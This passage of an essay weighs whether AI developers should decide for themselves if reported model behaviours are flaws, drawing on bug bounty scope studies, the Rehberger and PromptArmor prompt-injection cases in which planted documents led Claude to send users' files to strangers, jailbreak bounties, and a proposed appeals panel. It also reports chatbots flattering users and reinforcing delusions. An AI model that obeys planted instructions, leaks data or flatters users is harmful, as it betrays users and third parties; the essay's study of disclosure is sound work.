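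The argument has since moved to the courts. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, a few months after Florida did. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), so the sums may be large. The states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions (Newsroom America, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built stronger protections for young people than many of its competitors. Even if that is true, OpenAI could still have chosen to make ChatGPT agreeable. The states do not have to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted to encourage delusions, because their complaint is about the choice that led to them.

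### Which label pays, and when

A developer gains most from calling a behaviour a bug when the public is already angry and wants to know who is to blame. The label commits the developer to fixing the behaviour, but this hardly matters if the fix takes an afternoon. Calling the behaviour intended helps the developer most when the repair would be expensive and no journalists are paying attention.

If these incentives affect decisions, developers should tend to choose "intended" for privately reported behaviour that is costly to fix, and "bug" for publicly embarrassing behaviour that is cheap to reverse. The other two combinations are less clear:

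| | Reported privately | Publicly embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly to fix** | "Intended" | Could go either way: defend the design, or admit a bug and repair part of it |
| **Cheap to reverse** | A quiet fix, perhaps with no label at all | "Bug" |

The MCP dispute began with a private report about a behaviour that was hard to change, and Anthropic called the behaviour expected. It gave the same answer after the story became public, when the software was still just as hard to change. Grok's remarks and GPT-4o's flattery were both public, and their developers reversed them within hours or days. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, as the prediction would suggest. OpenAI's second account of the flattery fits the prediction badly, because the company volunteered the training choices that it could have left out by calling the flattery a bug.

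Even an honest developer would produce much of the same pattern. Accidents are often easy to reverse because a recent change caused them, while a behaviour that would take months to remove is more likely to be part of the design. Sudden, bizarre malfunctions also attract more journalists than old design decisions do. Counting how often developers use each word therefore cannot show that self-interest affects their decisions. It would be stronger evidence if a developer changed its answer when only the publicity had changed. For example, it might tell a researcher in March that the email assistant's forwarding is intended, then call it a bug in June after a newspaper has printed someone's private messages, even though the software is the same.

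## Do developers' decisions show a bias?

Nobody outside the companies has a large enough collection of reports and developers' responses to show whether publicity changes developers' minds. But outsiders can read developers' published rules on which reports they will accept. These rules are decisions too, because a developer that excludes a type of problem rejects every report of it in advance.

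In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh studied the rules of 264 AI developers. They took their list from the market research company Gartner's product directories in nine AI categories. It includes OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as much smaller companies, but leaves out companies that only put someone else's chatbot on their website. They looked for each developer's rules on the main bounty platforms, on the web, and in security.txt files, which websites use to tell researchers where to send reports.

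They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the developers, or 36%. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Seven developers explicitly refused all reports about AI, including Tripadvisor, which excluded its AI product as early as 2018.

These gaps are weak evidence of bias. Only 8% of the companies that make AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms, which outsiders may find harder to attack. Piao and colleagues think many of the other companies without a channel are young and have put growth ahead of security procedures. A developer may also accept reports of AI vulnerabilities even if its policy doesn't mention them. The company behind the coding assistant Cursor has such a policy, yet it has fixed a vulnerability that let hidden instructions run code through Cursor's agent.

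### What developers accept and refuse

The more detailed findings come from the 48 policies that mention AI. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages, each containing one idea, and sorted them by theme. To check that the sorting didn't depend on one person's judgement, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then sorted the rest.

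The team also counted how often developers placed each type of problem in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying the developer's model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
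| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper gives slightly different percentages for harmful output and hallucination in different places, so the counts are more reliable. But the counts are small. If two of the eight developers that exclude jailbreaks accepted them instead, the share that accept them would rise from 27% to 45%. The percentages also cover only developers that mention a given problem, and most of the 264 never mention model extraction.

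Developers gave several reasons for excluding a problem. Eight said reports of this kind did not show enough impact, and five said the behaviour could not be reliably reproduced. Four considered the risk low, and two said the problem could not be patched.

Seven developers said that the supposed attack was only expected model behaviour. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". "Expected" can mean either that the developer wants something to happen or that it knows it will happen. People expect a language model to invent a source now and then, for instance, even though they don't want it to. A developer that uses the word in the second sense can decline to fix a behaviour without admitting to having chosen it.

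Some of these reasons also concern how hard a behaviour is to fix, which doesn't affect whether it is a flaw. Google explained its exclusion of jailbreaks partly by saying that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". GitHub wrote that it accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. So developers openly consider the difficulty and drawbacks of a fix when they decide what to accept. This may be reasonable, because there is little point in paying for reports that nobody can act on. But it becomes a problem if people take "out of scope" to mean that nothing is wrong.

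### Why accept model theft but not jailbreaks?

The most suspicious result is that developers nearly always accept reports about theft of their own models but usually refuse reports about jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows the same contrast at Google, which accepted model theft under its abuse programme and excluded jailbreaks.

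Self-interest would explain this. A stolen model is a loss to the developer, whereas a jailbreak may harm someone else, such as the target of a scam the model helped write. Piao and colleagues suggest that developers accept reports of model extraction because their intellectual property is at risk, and Google gives that reason in its policy.

But the traditional definition of a vulnerability would explain it too. Copying a secret model breaches confidentiality, whereas coaxing a chatbot into writing something nasty doesn't involve breaking into anything. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Piao and colleagues compare this to using a spell-checker on an abusive message, which nobody expects the spell-checker's makers to prevent.

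The two explanations can be tested on problems where they predict different answers. Prompt injection, the kind of attack used on the email assistant, mainly hurts users, and nobody knows how to prevent it completely, so a developer thinking only of its own costs would want to exclude it. However, it can expose private data, which fits the traditional definition, and 10 of the 14 developers that mention it accept it. Conversely, the system prompt is the developer's own text, so a developer guarding only its own property would want to know when someone extracts it, yet Microsoft does not count that as a vulnerability.

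Both examples favour the traditional definition, though not decisively. A leak of users' data can also cost the developer a lot of money in lawsuits and lost customers, so accepting prompt injection as a flaw may be self-interested. Microsoft may think that its system prompts are not worth much to a thief.

Bug bounties offer little evidence that developers play down AI problems in general. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for these as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less.

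Academic researchers, who usually have no product to defend, have much the same priorities as the developers. More than half of the AI security papers the team examined were about model theft, poisoned training data and other technical attacks. But the papers came from four security conferences, where researchers would naturally submit that sort of work, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The traditional definition also explains why developers first excluded these problems better than it explains why they still do. Piao and colleagues examined 320 publicly reported incidents involving developers in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of developers accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, which probably exaggerates the share, but developers must know that people complain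 about these problems. Keeping a definition that excludes them is a choice, and it may be self-interested even if the definition was written long before AI chatbots existed.

Developers can also choose to widen the definition. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 accepts some problems that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It still excludes cases where a model merely produces forbidden content, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

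The same post describes programmes in which Anthropic even pays up to $35,000, and OpenAI $25,000, for a jailbreak that makes a model answer a set of dangerous questions about biology. Applicants must have relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These rewards suggest that developers are willing to hear about jailbreaks. But the agreement also removes much of the embarrassment that might make a developer refuse such reports, so a self-interested company might well run the same programme.

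### The report about Claude and users' files

Published rules can't show how developers handle individual reports. In October 2025, however, Anthropic changed its answer to one report within five days.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found that a malicious document could make Claude send a user's private files and past conversations to a stranger. He reported this through HackerOne on 25 October. According to his post *Claude Pirate*, the report was closed an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", with the explanation that this was a model safety issue.

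Rehberger disagreed. "Safety protects you from accidents," he wrote. "Security protects you from adversaries." He was right under the traditional definition of security, because a stranger who obtains someone's files has breached confidentiality, whether by fooling a model or guessing a password.

After Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic told him that the problem was in scope after all, as SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* confirms. In an update dated 30 October, he wrote that Anthropic had confirmed the report should not have been closed, and that there had been "a process hiccup" which the company would work on.

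That explanation is believable. Nobody is likely to have worked out the cost of a repair in an hour. The attack worked by tricking the model, so a hurried reviewer could easily have filed it with jailbreaks and other safety problems, which Anthropic handles separately. Anthropic had also warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to attackers, and advised users to watch it and stop it if necessary. A reviewer who knew this may have assumed the company had already accepted the risk.

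Still, the mistake happened to save Anthropic work. If the only problem was that the report had gone to the wrong team, someone could have passed it to the right one, as OpenAI's reviewers may do between their two programmes. Instead, Anthropic closed it, and there is no sign that anyone there would have looked again if Rehberger had kept quiet.

This change of answer to the same report about the same software looks like evidence of self-interest, since publicity can embarrass a company. But publicity also gets senior people to read a report that a junior reviewer may have skimmed, and they may change the answer simply because they can see that it was wrong. Anthropic doesn't always give way under pressure, either. It stood by its position on the Model Context Protocol through much heavier publicity, though its case there was stronger.

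The weakness remained after Anthropic accepted the report. In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, an agent that does office work with the files on a person's computer. Two days later the security company PromptArmor showed that the same weakness could expose those files. PromptArmor wrote in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" the problem Rehberger found. The Decoder also reported, in *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, that the weakness was known before Cowork existed.

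PromptArmor said it went public because Anthropic had already acknowledged the risk and was leaving users to deal with it. Anthropic advised people not to give Cowork access to sensitive files while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI products for weaknesses, so it also stood to gain from the attention. But its complaint was fair, because Cowork was meant for ordinary office workers, who can't be expected to recognise an attack in progress.

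This time Anthropic confirmed that it planned to update Cowork, including the part involved in this weakness (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). It later changed the design (InfoQ, 2026). In May it published an account of its security methods that listed this weakness among the risks it had missed. Willison (2026) praised the account.

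For about eleven weeks, Anthropic accepted that the problem was legitimate to report, but users were no safer. The repair may have been difficult, or the people building Cowork may not have known about the October report. Changing a report's label takes a developer almost no work compared with repairing the problem. Anyone looking for bias would therefore need to check what happened after reports were accepted, as well as how many were refused.

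### How to tell bias from error

A single wrong rejection could result from bias, honest error, overload or a real disagreement about what counts as a flaw. Across hundreds of reports, these causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Where wrong rejections should appear |
|---|---|
| Bias | Mostly where a fix is expensive, with corrections mainly after publicity |
| Honest error | At all levels of cost, alongside some wrong acceptances |
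| Overload | Mostly in busy periods |
| Real disagreement | Rarely under the developer's own definition, often under a broader one |

The most direct way to look for these patterns is a blind re-review. Outside experts would judge a sample of old reports using the developer's written standard and the evidence its staff had, without knowing what the developer decided or what a fix would cost. The sample would include some accepted reports so that the experts couldn't assume the developer had refused them all.

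Suppose reviewers re-examine 200 reports that a developer rejected, 100 about behaviours that are cheap to fix and 100 about behaviours that are expensive to fix. They conclude that the developer should have accepted 8 of the first group and 24 of the second. Carelessness alone would not produce that difference, because a careless developer makes mistakes whatever the repair costs.

But expensive problems may also be harder to judge. If that explains the difference, the developer should also have made more mistakes in the other direction, accepting expensive reports it should have refused. Checking the accepted reports in the sample would show whether it did. If nearly all the extra mistakes saved the developer money, bias would be the more likely explanation.

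To test for overload, the experts could compare decisions made in busy weeks with those made in quiet ones. Companies are already tightening their checks and building AI filters to cope with the number of submissions, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Overload may also produce mistakes that mostly favour the developer, since closing a report takes less time than reproducing an attack. This could happen without any reviewer being biased, but the company would still benefit from having too few reviewers, and it decides how many to employ.

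Real disagreement would show up if the experts judged each report twice, first by the developer's definition and then by a broader one, such as the definition that includes violations of an implicit policy. If they agreed with the developer only the first time, the developer's reviewers would be applying the rules correctly. Any bias would then lie in how the developer wrote the rules, and re-examining individual reports would not reveal it.

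A second test would compare how often developers reverse rejections with and without publicity. Suppose a developer reverses 30 of every 100 rejections that reporters publicise, but only 6 of every 100 that reporters privately ask it to reconsider. The gap would suggest bias, but it could also arise because researchers tend to publicise their strongest cases and because publicised reports get more attention from senior staff.

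A developer could separate these effects by taking rejected reports that nobody had publicised, choosing those that blind reviewers considered as strong as the publicised ones, and passing a random half to the same senior staff. If the staff reversed about 30% of those rejections, publicity had probably worked by getting people to read the reports properly. If they reversed only 6%, they had probably reacted to the publicity itself in the earlier cases. This experiment would also test the prediction that developers call a behaviour intended when the report is private and the repair is costly.

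There is some evidence that outside pressure affects the rules for reporting jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares two of Anthropic's programmes. People who report jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction must be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. But anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and can publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic opened this second programme after the US government reportedly had the model suspended because of its hacking abilities.

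Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to external pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, but Anthropic may have good grounds for more secrecy about weapons, because instructions for making one remain dangerous after a developer has repaired its model. Both writers have a stake in the argument, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

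The third test needs only published statistics. Developers could state how many reports they received about each type of problem, how many they rejected and why, and how many rejections they later reversed. A high rejection rate would not prove much on its own, because many submissions are worthless. But if a developer wrote "expected behaviour" far more often on reports of problems that were expensive to fix, outsiders would know to examine those rejections first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, more narrowly, that developers publish how often they override an independent expert's assessment of a jailbreak.

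No AI developer appears to have published the data needed for any of these tests. Piao and colleagues studied policies and had no access to individual decisions or private bounty programmes. Even complete rejection statistics would leave out reports that nobody answers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that developers sometimes ignore such reports because a written acknowledgement could help someone sue them later, but an overworked or badly organised team could also have failed to respond.

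The forum post about safety bounties shows how little outsiders can conclude without this information. By mid-2026 OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. But perhaps too few people knew about the programme, or OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The rejected reports would help settle the question, but only OpenAI and the people who sent them know what they contained.

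## What is the case for leaving the decision to the developer?

Even if developers lean towards answers that suit them, it might still be best to let them decide. Other arrangements have drawbacks too, and a slightly biased expert may get more cases right than an impartial outsider. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule makes this kind of argument about public institutions in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), where he calls the maxim against judging one's own cause a "misleading half-truth".

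Vermeule points out that American government has many exceptions to the rule that no one should judge their own case. Members of Congress vote on their own salaries. Many federal agencies write rules, investigate people for breaking them and then decide those same cases. If someone asks a Supreme Court justice to withdraw from a case because of bias, that justice rules on the request, and nobody can review the decision. Vermeule doesn't defend all these arrangements, but he argues that a conflict of interest is never enough to condemn an institution. Critics also have to show that the conflict is avoidable, and that avoiding it would do more good than harm.

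An impartial judge can be expensive and slow, and may know less than an interested one. Whoever appoints the judge may gain control over the institution being judged. People may also do less when they have no stake in the result, a loss of what Vermeule calls "energy". He was writing about public bodies, which answer to voters and courts in ways that a company does not, but most of the arguments AI developers could make for judging their own systems rest on the same drawbacks.

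### The developer knows what it meant

The developer's staff know best what they meant the system to do. Suppose the email assistant refuses to summarise a message about a bankruptcy. This could be a bug, or the developer's lawyers could have asked for it. An outsider would have to guess, and a wrong guess might lead engineers to change something that works. American courts let judges rule on their own alleged bias partly for a similar reason, which is that a second judge would not know the background of the case.

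But the developer may have intended the wrong thing. A carmaker can say with authority whether it meant the brakes to engage gently, but anyone with a test track can help determine whether they stop the car in time.

A company may not have a single intention. OpenAI's written policy was that GPT-4o should not flatter people, but one of its training signals rewarded flattery, so an honest employee could have said either that OpenAI wanted flattery or that it didn't. A sincere developer also has trouble convincing others. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, discusses a president who shuts down an investigation into himself because he believes he is innocent. He may be deluding himself, and even if he is right, hardly anyone but his committed supporters will believe it.

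### Only the developer has the evidence and can make the repair

The developer has the logs and failure rates that a reporter lacks, and it can test whether a repair breaks something else. Outsiders who make decisions about ordinary software already rely on developers for this kind of knowledge. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, described the organisations that assign CVE identifiers when no other authority is responsible. He said they depend on the software's makers for expertise, and that an overloaded maker can delay them.

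Vermeule argues that people with a stake in a decision have the most incentive to learn about it, so impartial judges will often be less well informed.

His example of juries suggests a way round the problem, though. Medieval English courts chose jurors from the neighbourhood, who might already know the facts. Modern courts exclude people who know about the case, and the two sides present the evidence to the jury. A developer could likewise give its logs and failure rates to whoever makes the decision. If it refuses to share them, its argument that it must decide because only it has the evidence is circular.

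The developer may have honest reasons to refuse to share what it knows. Logs contain users' private conversations, and details of a safety filter would help people get past it. These concerns justify removing names or showing the material only to a few people who have promised to keep it secret. Other knowledge is harder to share, such as an engineer's sense of which repairs will cause trouble later. Defenders of letting legislators draw their own electoral districts similarly argue that legislators know their constituents in ways they can't easily write down. But legislators have also used that knowledge to draw districts that keep them in office.

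The developer's ability to fix a behaviour is a weaker reason to let it decide whether the behaviour is a flaw. People can recognise a flaw without being able to fix it, just as a homeowner can see that a wall leans even if only a builder may be able to straighten it.

### Product behaviour involves trade-offs

Some disputes over whether a behaviour is a flaw have no factual answer because they involve a trade-off. An assistant that asks for confirmation before sending each email is safer than one that doesn't, but more tiresome to use. A chatbot that refuses more requests will turn away more criminals, but also more people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as crime novelists. The security researcher Michael Bargury, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), places every AI agent on a spectrum between power and risk, because an attacker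 who takes control of an agent can do anything it could do for its user. The company has a fair claim to make these choices because it builds the product and loses customers if it chooses badly.

The danger of outside control strengthens this argument. When the framers of the American constitution debated who should pay members of Congress, James Madison thought it indecent for them to set their own salaries. But one alternative was for the state governments to pay them, and Alexander Hamilton warned that "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The convention let Congress set its own pay. A government body that could declare a chatbot's answers flawed would have similar power over its developer. It might object first to leaked emails and later to answers that embarrass ministers.

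However, a developer's right to choose is strongest when the people who bear the risk know about it and can go elsewhere. Bargury objects that users are "forced to live with" developers' choices, and he wants researchers to demonstrate attacks publicly so that customers can see what they are accepting. But some of the people at risk are not customers. If the email assistant leaks a message, the person who wrote it may never have heard of the product. Developers can choose what their products do, but they shouldn't decide how safe those products have to be, just as restaurants don't set their own hygiene standards.

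### Some behaviours are common to all models

Every language model sometimes invents facts, and attackers can trick every model that reads untrusted text. If each example counted as a separate flaw, the list would be endless, and customers would learn little from it.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes this case about the CVE catalogue. The company proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no, because weaknesses such as a tendency to leak training data are "properties of machine learning systems as a class".

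NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a website's form, and the website passes them on without checking them. The database then does what it was designed to do, and the fault lies with the website. Similarly, NVIDIA would put the fault in the application that gives strangers access to a model without checking what they send or limiting what comes out. It allows one possible exception, for a model that an attacker has corrupted by planting bad examples in its training data. Such a model is a distinct object that people can identify and stop using.

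Bargury reaches a related conclusion about prompt injection. He argues that nobody can fix it, and that blocking one malicious prompt achieves little because someone will find another, often the same day. He would treat these prompts like malware. Researchers share the details of each new virus publicly so that everyone can look out for it, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows.

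These are good reasons not to issue a CVE identifier for every successful prompt, but weaker reasons to say that nothing is wrong. A weakness shared by a whole class of products can still do harm. Most cars sold in the 1950s had no seat belts, and people died as a result. Models can also share a weakness to very different degrees. If hidden instructions work on one model in 2 attempts out of 100 and on another in 40, a customer choosing between them would want to know.

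Under NVIDIA's argument, the email assistant also still has a fault, but it lies in the application that lets the model send messages without asking the user. The same company often makes both the model and the application, so it would still have something to fix. When different companies make them, each may pass responsibility to someone else. In the Model Context Protocol dispute, Anthropic left it to product makers to check commands, and the makers of several coding assistants left it to users who had clicked "approve".

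NVIDIA has an interest in this question because it publishes AI models. But it also makes AI frameworks, which would receive CVE identifiers under its proposal, so self-interest doesn't fully explain its position.

Bargury's argument helps developers even less. He calls prompt injection "a design choice" and concludes that asking researchers to report it privately gives users a false sense of security. He still thinks private reports about an agent's architecture can be useful, because a developer can make a risky choice without realising it. But a developer that uses his reasoning to reject a report has little basis for asking the reporter to keep it private.

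### There are too many reports, and many are wrong

AI tools now find weaknesses in software and write the reports, so the people who read them have far more to do than they had a year ago. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one count had reached 97,664 new CVE identifiers for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports that software projects on GitHub received about 550 private vulnerability reports a week in January and more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Blocking a few prolific senders would not help much, because GitHub found that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume (Cyber Daily, 2026).

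A large share of reports are worthless. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 1 October Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The problem is partly an old one, as Google had earlier said that about 90% of submissions had little or no practical significance. But bad reports now take longer to recognise. Participants at the CVE Program's forum said that wrong reports often look as professional as right ones. Some were receiving ten times as many reports as before, and many described burnout.

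Others have seen reports become more accurate during the year. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty on 1 February because of junk submissions. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Madison Ficorilli of GitHub likewise said that "AI slop" filled the first four months of 2026 but that the models had since begun to produce mostly valid reports. Google's experience in October was evidently worse, perhaps because rewards of up to $31,337 attract people who submit reports whether or not they are valid.

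Nearly all these figures concern ordinary software, and Google kept its separate bounty for AI products open. The figures show how badly reports can overwhelm a triage team, but not how many reports about AI behaviour developers receive.

The *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) found that less than 1% of the identifiers added by two large issuers needed immediate action. That may reassure customers deciding what to repair first, but it is less useful to triage staff, who have to read a report before they know how urgent it is.

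Suppose an AI developer receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 150 are valid, and an outside expert needs two hours to judge each one. Judging them all would take 2,000 hours a month, or the work of about twelve people. If the developer judges them first, correctly rejects the 850 invalid reports, and one in ten of those reporters disputes the rejection, outside experts would have only 85 cases to judge. That would take 170 hours, or the work of about one person.

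Some sports already let players act as their own judges. Vermeule notes that players at local tennis tournaments call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive and are brought in only for the last and most important matches. The comparison makes judging by developers look slightly safer than it is. Each tennis player calls the balls on their own side, so a player who cheats can expect the same in return, whereas a developer makes all the calls. Vermeule adds that even the tennis arrangement is fragile, and that selfish calls become more common as the match nears its end.

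### Outside rulings could do harm

An outside ruling takes time, and attackers can act before it arrives. Hamilton made a similar point when he defended the president's power to pardon traitors. A quick pardon might end a rebellion, but Congress would take too long to assemble, and "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." Engineers who have to prepare evidence for a hearing also have less time for repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a vulnerability is exploitable than it would take to fix it.

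But a developer that accepts a report can start work without waiting for a ruling. An outside judge matters mainly when the developer has rejected the report, and then there is no repair to delay. Nims advised fixing problems instead of debating them, and developers can already do that when the repair takes little work. Ficorilli has noticed maintainers making fixes for reports that merely look valid, because checking them properly would take too long.

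Vermeule's point about energy can also count against developers, because an interested party works hard mostly for its own interests. A developer needs no encouragement to investigate the theft of its model, but when a complaint concerns harm to strangers, the person who reported it may well have the most energy to pursue it.

A more serious risk is that developers would become less candid. If an outside judge could treat every admitted limitation as evidence of a flaw, lawyers would advise developers to admit fewer. Under such a rule, OpenAI's second account of GPT-4o's flattery might have been much shorter. But if admissions could never count against a developer, it could excuse any behaviour by admitting to it.

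Vermeule recommends judging a new safeguard by what it adds to the existing ones, and its harms can be judged the same way. Developers already know that their documents may end up in court, and OpenAI published its account anyway. An outside judge who could not award damages would probably add little to developers' fear of litigation, though one whose rulings plaintiffs could use in court would add more.

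### Which powers do these arguments support?

The developer writes the standard, applies it to reports and holds the evidence. Vermeule's considerations support these powers to different degrees:

| Argument | Cost of an impartial judge | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what it meant | Lost expertise | Applying the standard, but only on questions of intent |
| Has the evidence and can make repairs | Lost expertise | Applying the standard at first review |
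| Trade-offs | Lost independence | Writing the standard, where informed customers bear the risk |
| Common to all models | Money and time | Writing rules against repetitive reports |
| Too many reports | Money and time | Applying the standard at first review |
| Harm from outside rulings | Lost energy | Acting first in emergencies, and keeping some internal documents private |

The case for letting the developer keep the evidence to itself is the weakest. Privacy and security justify limits on who sees it, but almost every other argument for the developer's authority would be more convincing if someone else could check the facts. The case for letting the developer make the first decision is strong, mainly because nobody else has the resources to read everything, but nothing in the table shows that this decision should also be final.

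Vermeule often prefers to leave a decision where it is and add some other protection. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but the framers required a two-thirds vote to guard against abuse. American law also makes many agencies use different staff to prosecute and to judge, although it exempts the heads of those agencies. Similarly, a developer could require a second signature before anyone calls an expensive problem intended, and it could keep its reviewers separate from the team whose budget would pay for the repair. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake when Anthropic closed Johann Rehberger's report about stolen files within an hour.

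These protections would still depend on the developer's good faith. Hardly anyone can see the reports that an AI developer rejects, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the protections worked. The framers had less reason to worry about letting Congress set its own pay. Vermeule suggests that they trusted Congress partly because salaries are so visible that voters would notice greed. One delegate, Roger Sherman, feared that members would pay themselves too little.

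## Could an independent panel decide disputed reports?

Requiring a second signature, or separating reviewers from the people who pay for repairs, still leaves every decision to the developer's own staff. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a system called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which the developer still decides first but a reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel.

### From model card to ruling

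Cattell and colleagues want developers to publish a longer model card than usual before any reports come in, so that the panel has something to judge the system against. The card would cover the whole system as well as the model inside it, because the two can behave differently. For example, a model may be able to produce hate speech that a filter stops users from seeing.

In the card, the developer states what the system is for and gives as many exact measures of success as possible. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise to flag at most one harmless file in 1,000 and miss at most one malicious file in ten. The developer also lists known problems it doesn't expect to solve within a year.

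Suppose the company behind the email assistant publishes such a card. It promises that no more than 1% of the assistant's summaries will contain a false statement, and it excludes messages in languages other than English. If a user finds false summaries, the report would go through these stages:

1. The reporter submits the messages, the false summaries, and an argument that they break a promise in the card. A single example is enough to open a report.
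2. At triage, the developer checks that the examples show what the reporter says they show. If they don't, it can reject the report on technical grounds.
3. The developer then compares the behaviour with the card. It can reject the report as out of scope (the messages were in Polish, say) or because the behaviour fits the system's stated intent. If the examples are incomplete or unrepresentative, it can reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.
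4. The reporter can appeal to the panel against a rejection on any of these grounds.
5. The panel decides whether the flaw exists and violates the card, and may ask the developer for its own data first.

The developer's data may contain trade secrets or private messages, so the panel can examine it confidentially. A developer could then prove that its system is working within normal limits without publishing anything sensitive. The panel and the developer decide together whether the reporter may also see the data.

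The drawback is that a reporter could lose because of evidence that the developer helped keep from them and that they therefore couldn't challenge. The panel could make this fairer by always telling the reporter how many cases the developer's data covered, how the developer chose them and how many failed, since this information would rarely reveal a secret.

If the panel rules for the reporter, the flaw is officially recognised and the developer is supposed to start repairing it. The developer would also keep the reporter's examples and rerun them on later versions, since a fault that disappears from one version may return in the next. But Cattell and colleagues describe no penalty for a developer that ignores a ruling. A developer can also accept that a problem is real and still take months to deal with it, as Anthropic did with the file-stealing report.

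The proposal also covers uses that the developer never planned. If people start using the email assistant to explain letters from their doctors, a "common use" clause in the card would bring that use into scope once it passed a threshold, such as a percentage of users. The developer would check for new common uses every three or six months.

If someone reports a flaw in such a use before the developer updates the card, the panel would decide whether the use is common and how serious and widespread the harm is, and would ask the developer about technical constraints. It could then recommend treating the report like any other, suggest a change to the card, or advise on temporary protections. It could also decide that the public should know about a problem that remains out of scope.

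This clause would be hard to enforce against an unwilling developer, because the developer would set the threshold and hold the data on how people use its product. Cattell and colleagues hope that an independent body will eventually keep an industry-wide list of common uses.

### Why the developer shouldn't have the last word

Cattell and colleagues oppose giving the developer sole authority. One of their reasons is that publishing a refused report, the usual recourse with ordinary software, works less well for many complaints about AI.

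Someone who reports that a moderation system is unfair to one political party might publish 50 deleted posts that look damning, and the developer might reply that they are unrepresentative. Readers can't check either claim, so many will believe whichever side they already preferred. Some people can also attract publicity more easily than others. Cattell and colleagues point out that The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI drew attention partly because of the newspaper's money and audience, which most people with a complaint don't have.

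A panel would sometimes help developers too. If a reporter with a political agenda submits a misleading sample, the public is more likely to believe a panel that rejects it than a company that denies it. This gives developers some reason to take part voluntarily, although those with the weakest cases would have the least.

Cattell and colleagues suggest that the outside experts whom policymakers want to audit AI systems could also serve as the panel, though they don't say who would pay for this work. They expect reporters and developers to settle the vast majority of cases themselves, as happens with software vulnerabilities.

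That may be too hopeful, because the two sides in a software dispute at least share a definition of a vulnerability. In the earlier example, outside experts had 85 cases a month because only a tenth of rejected reporters disputed the decision. If appeals were free and half of all rejected reporters appealed, the experts would have 425.

### The panel applies a card that the developer wrote

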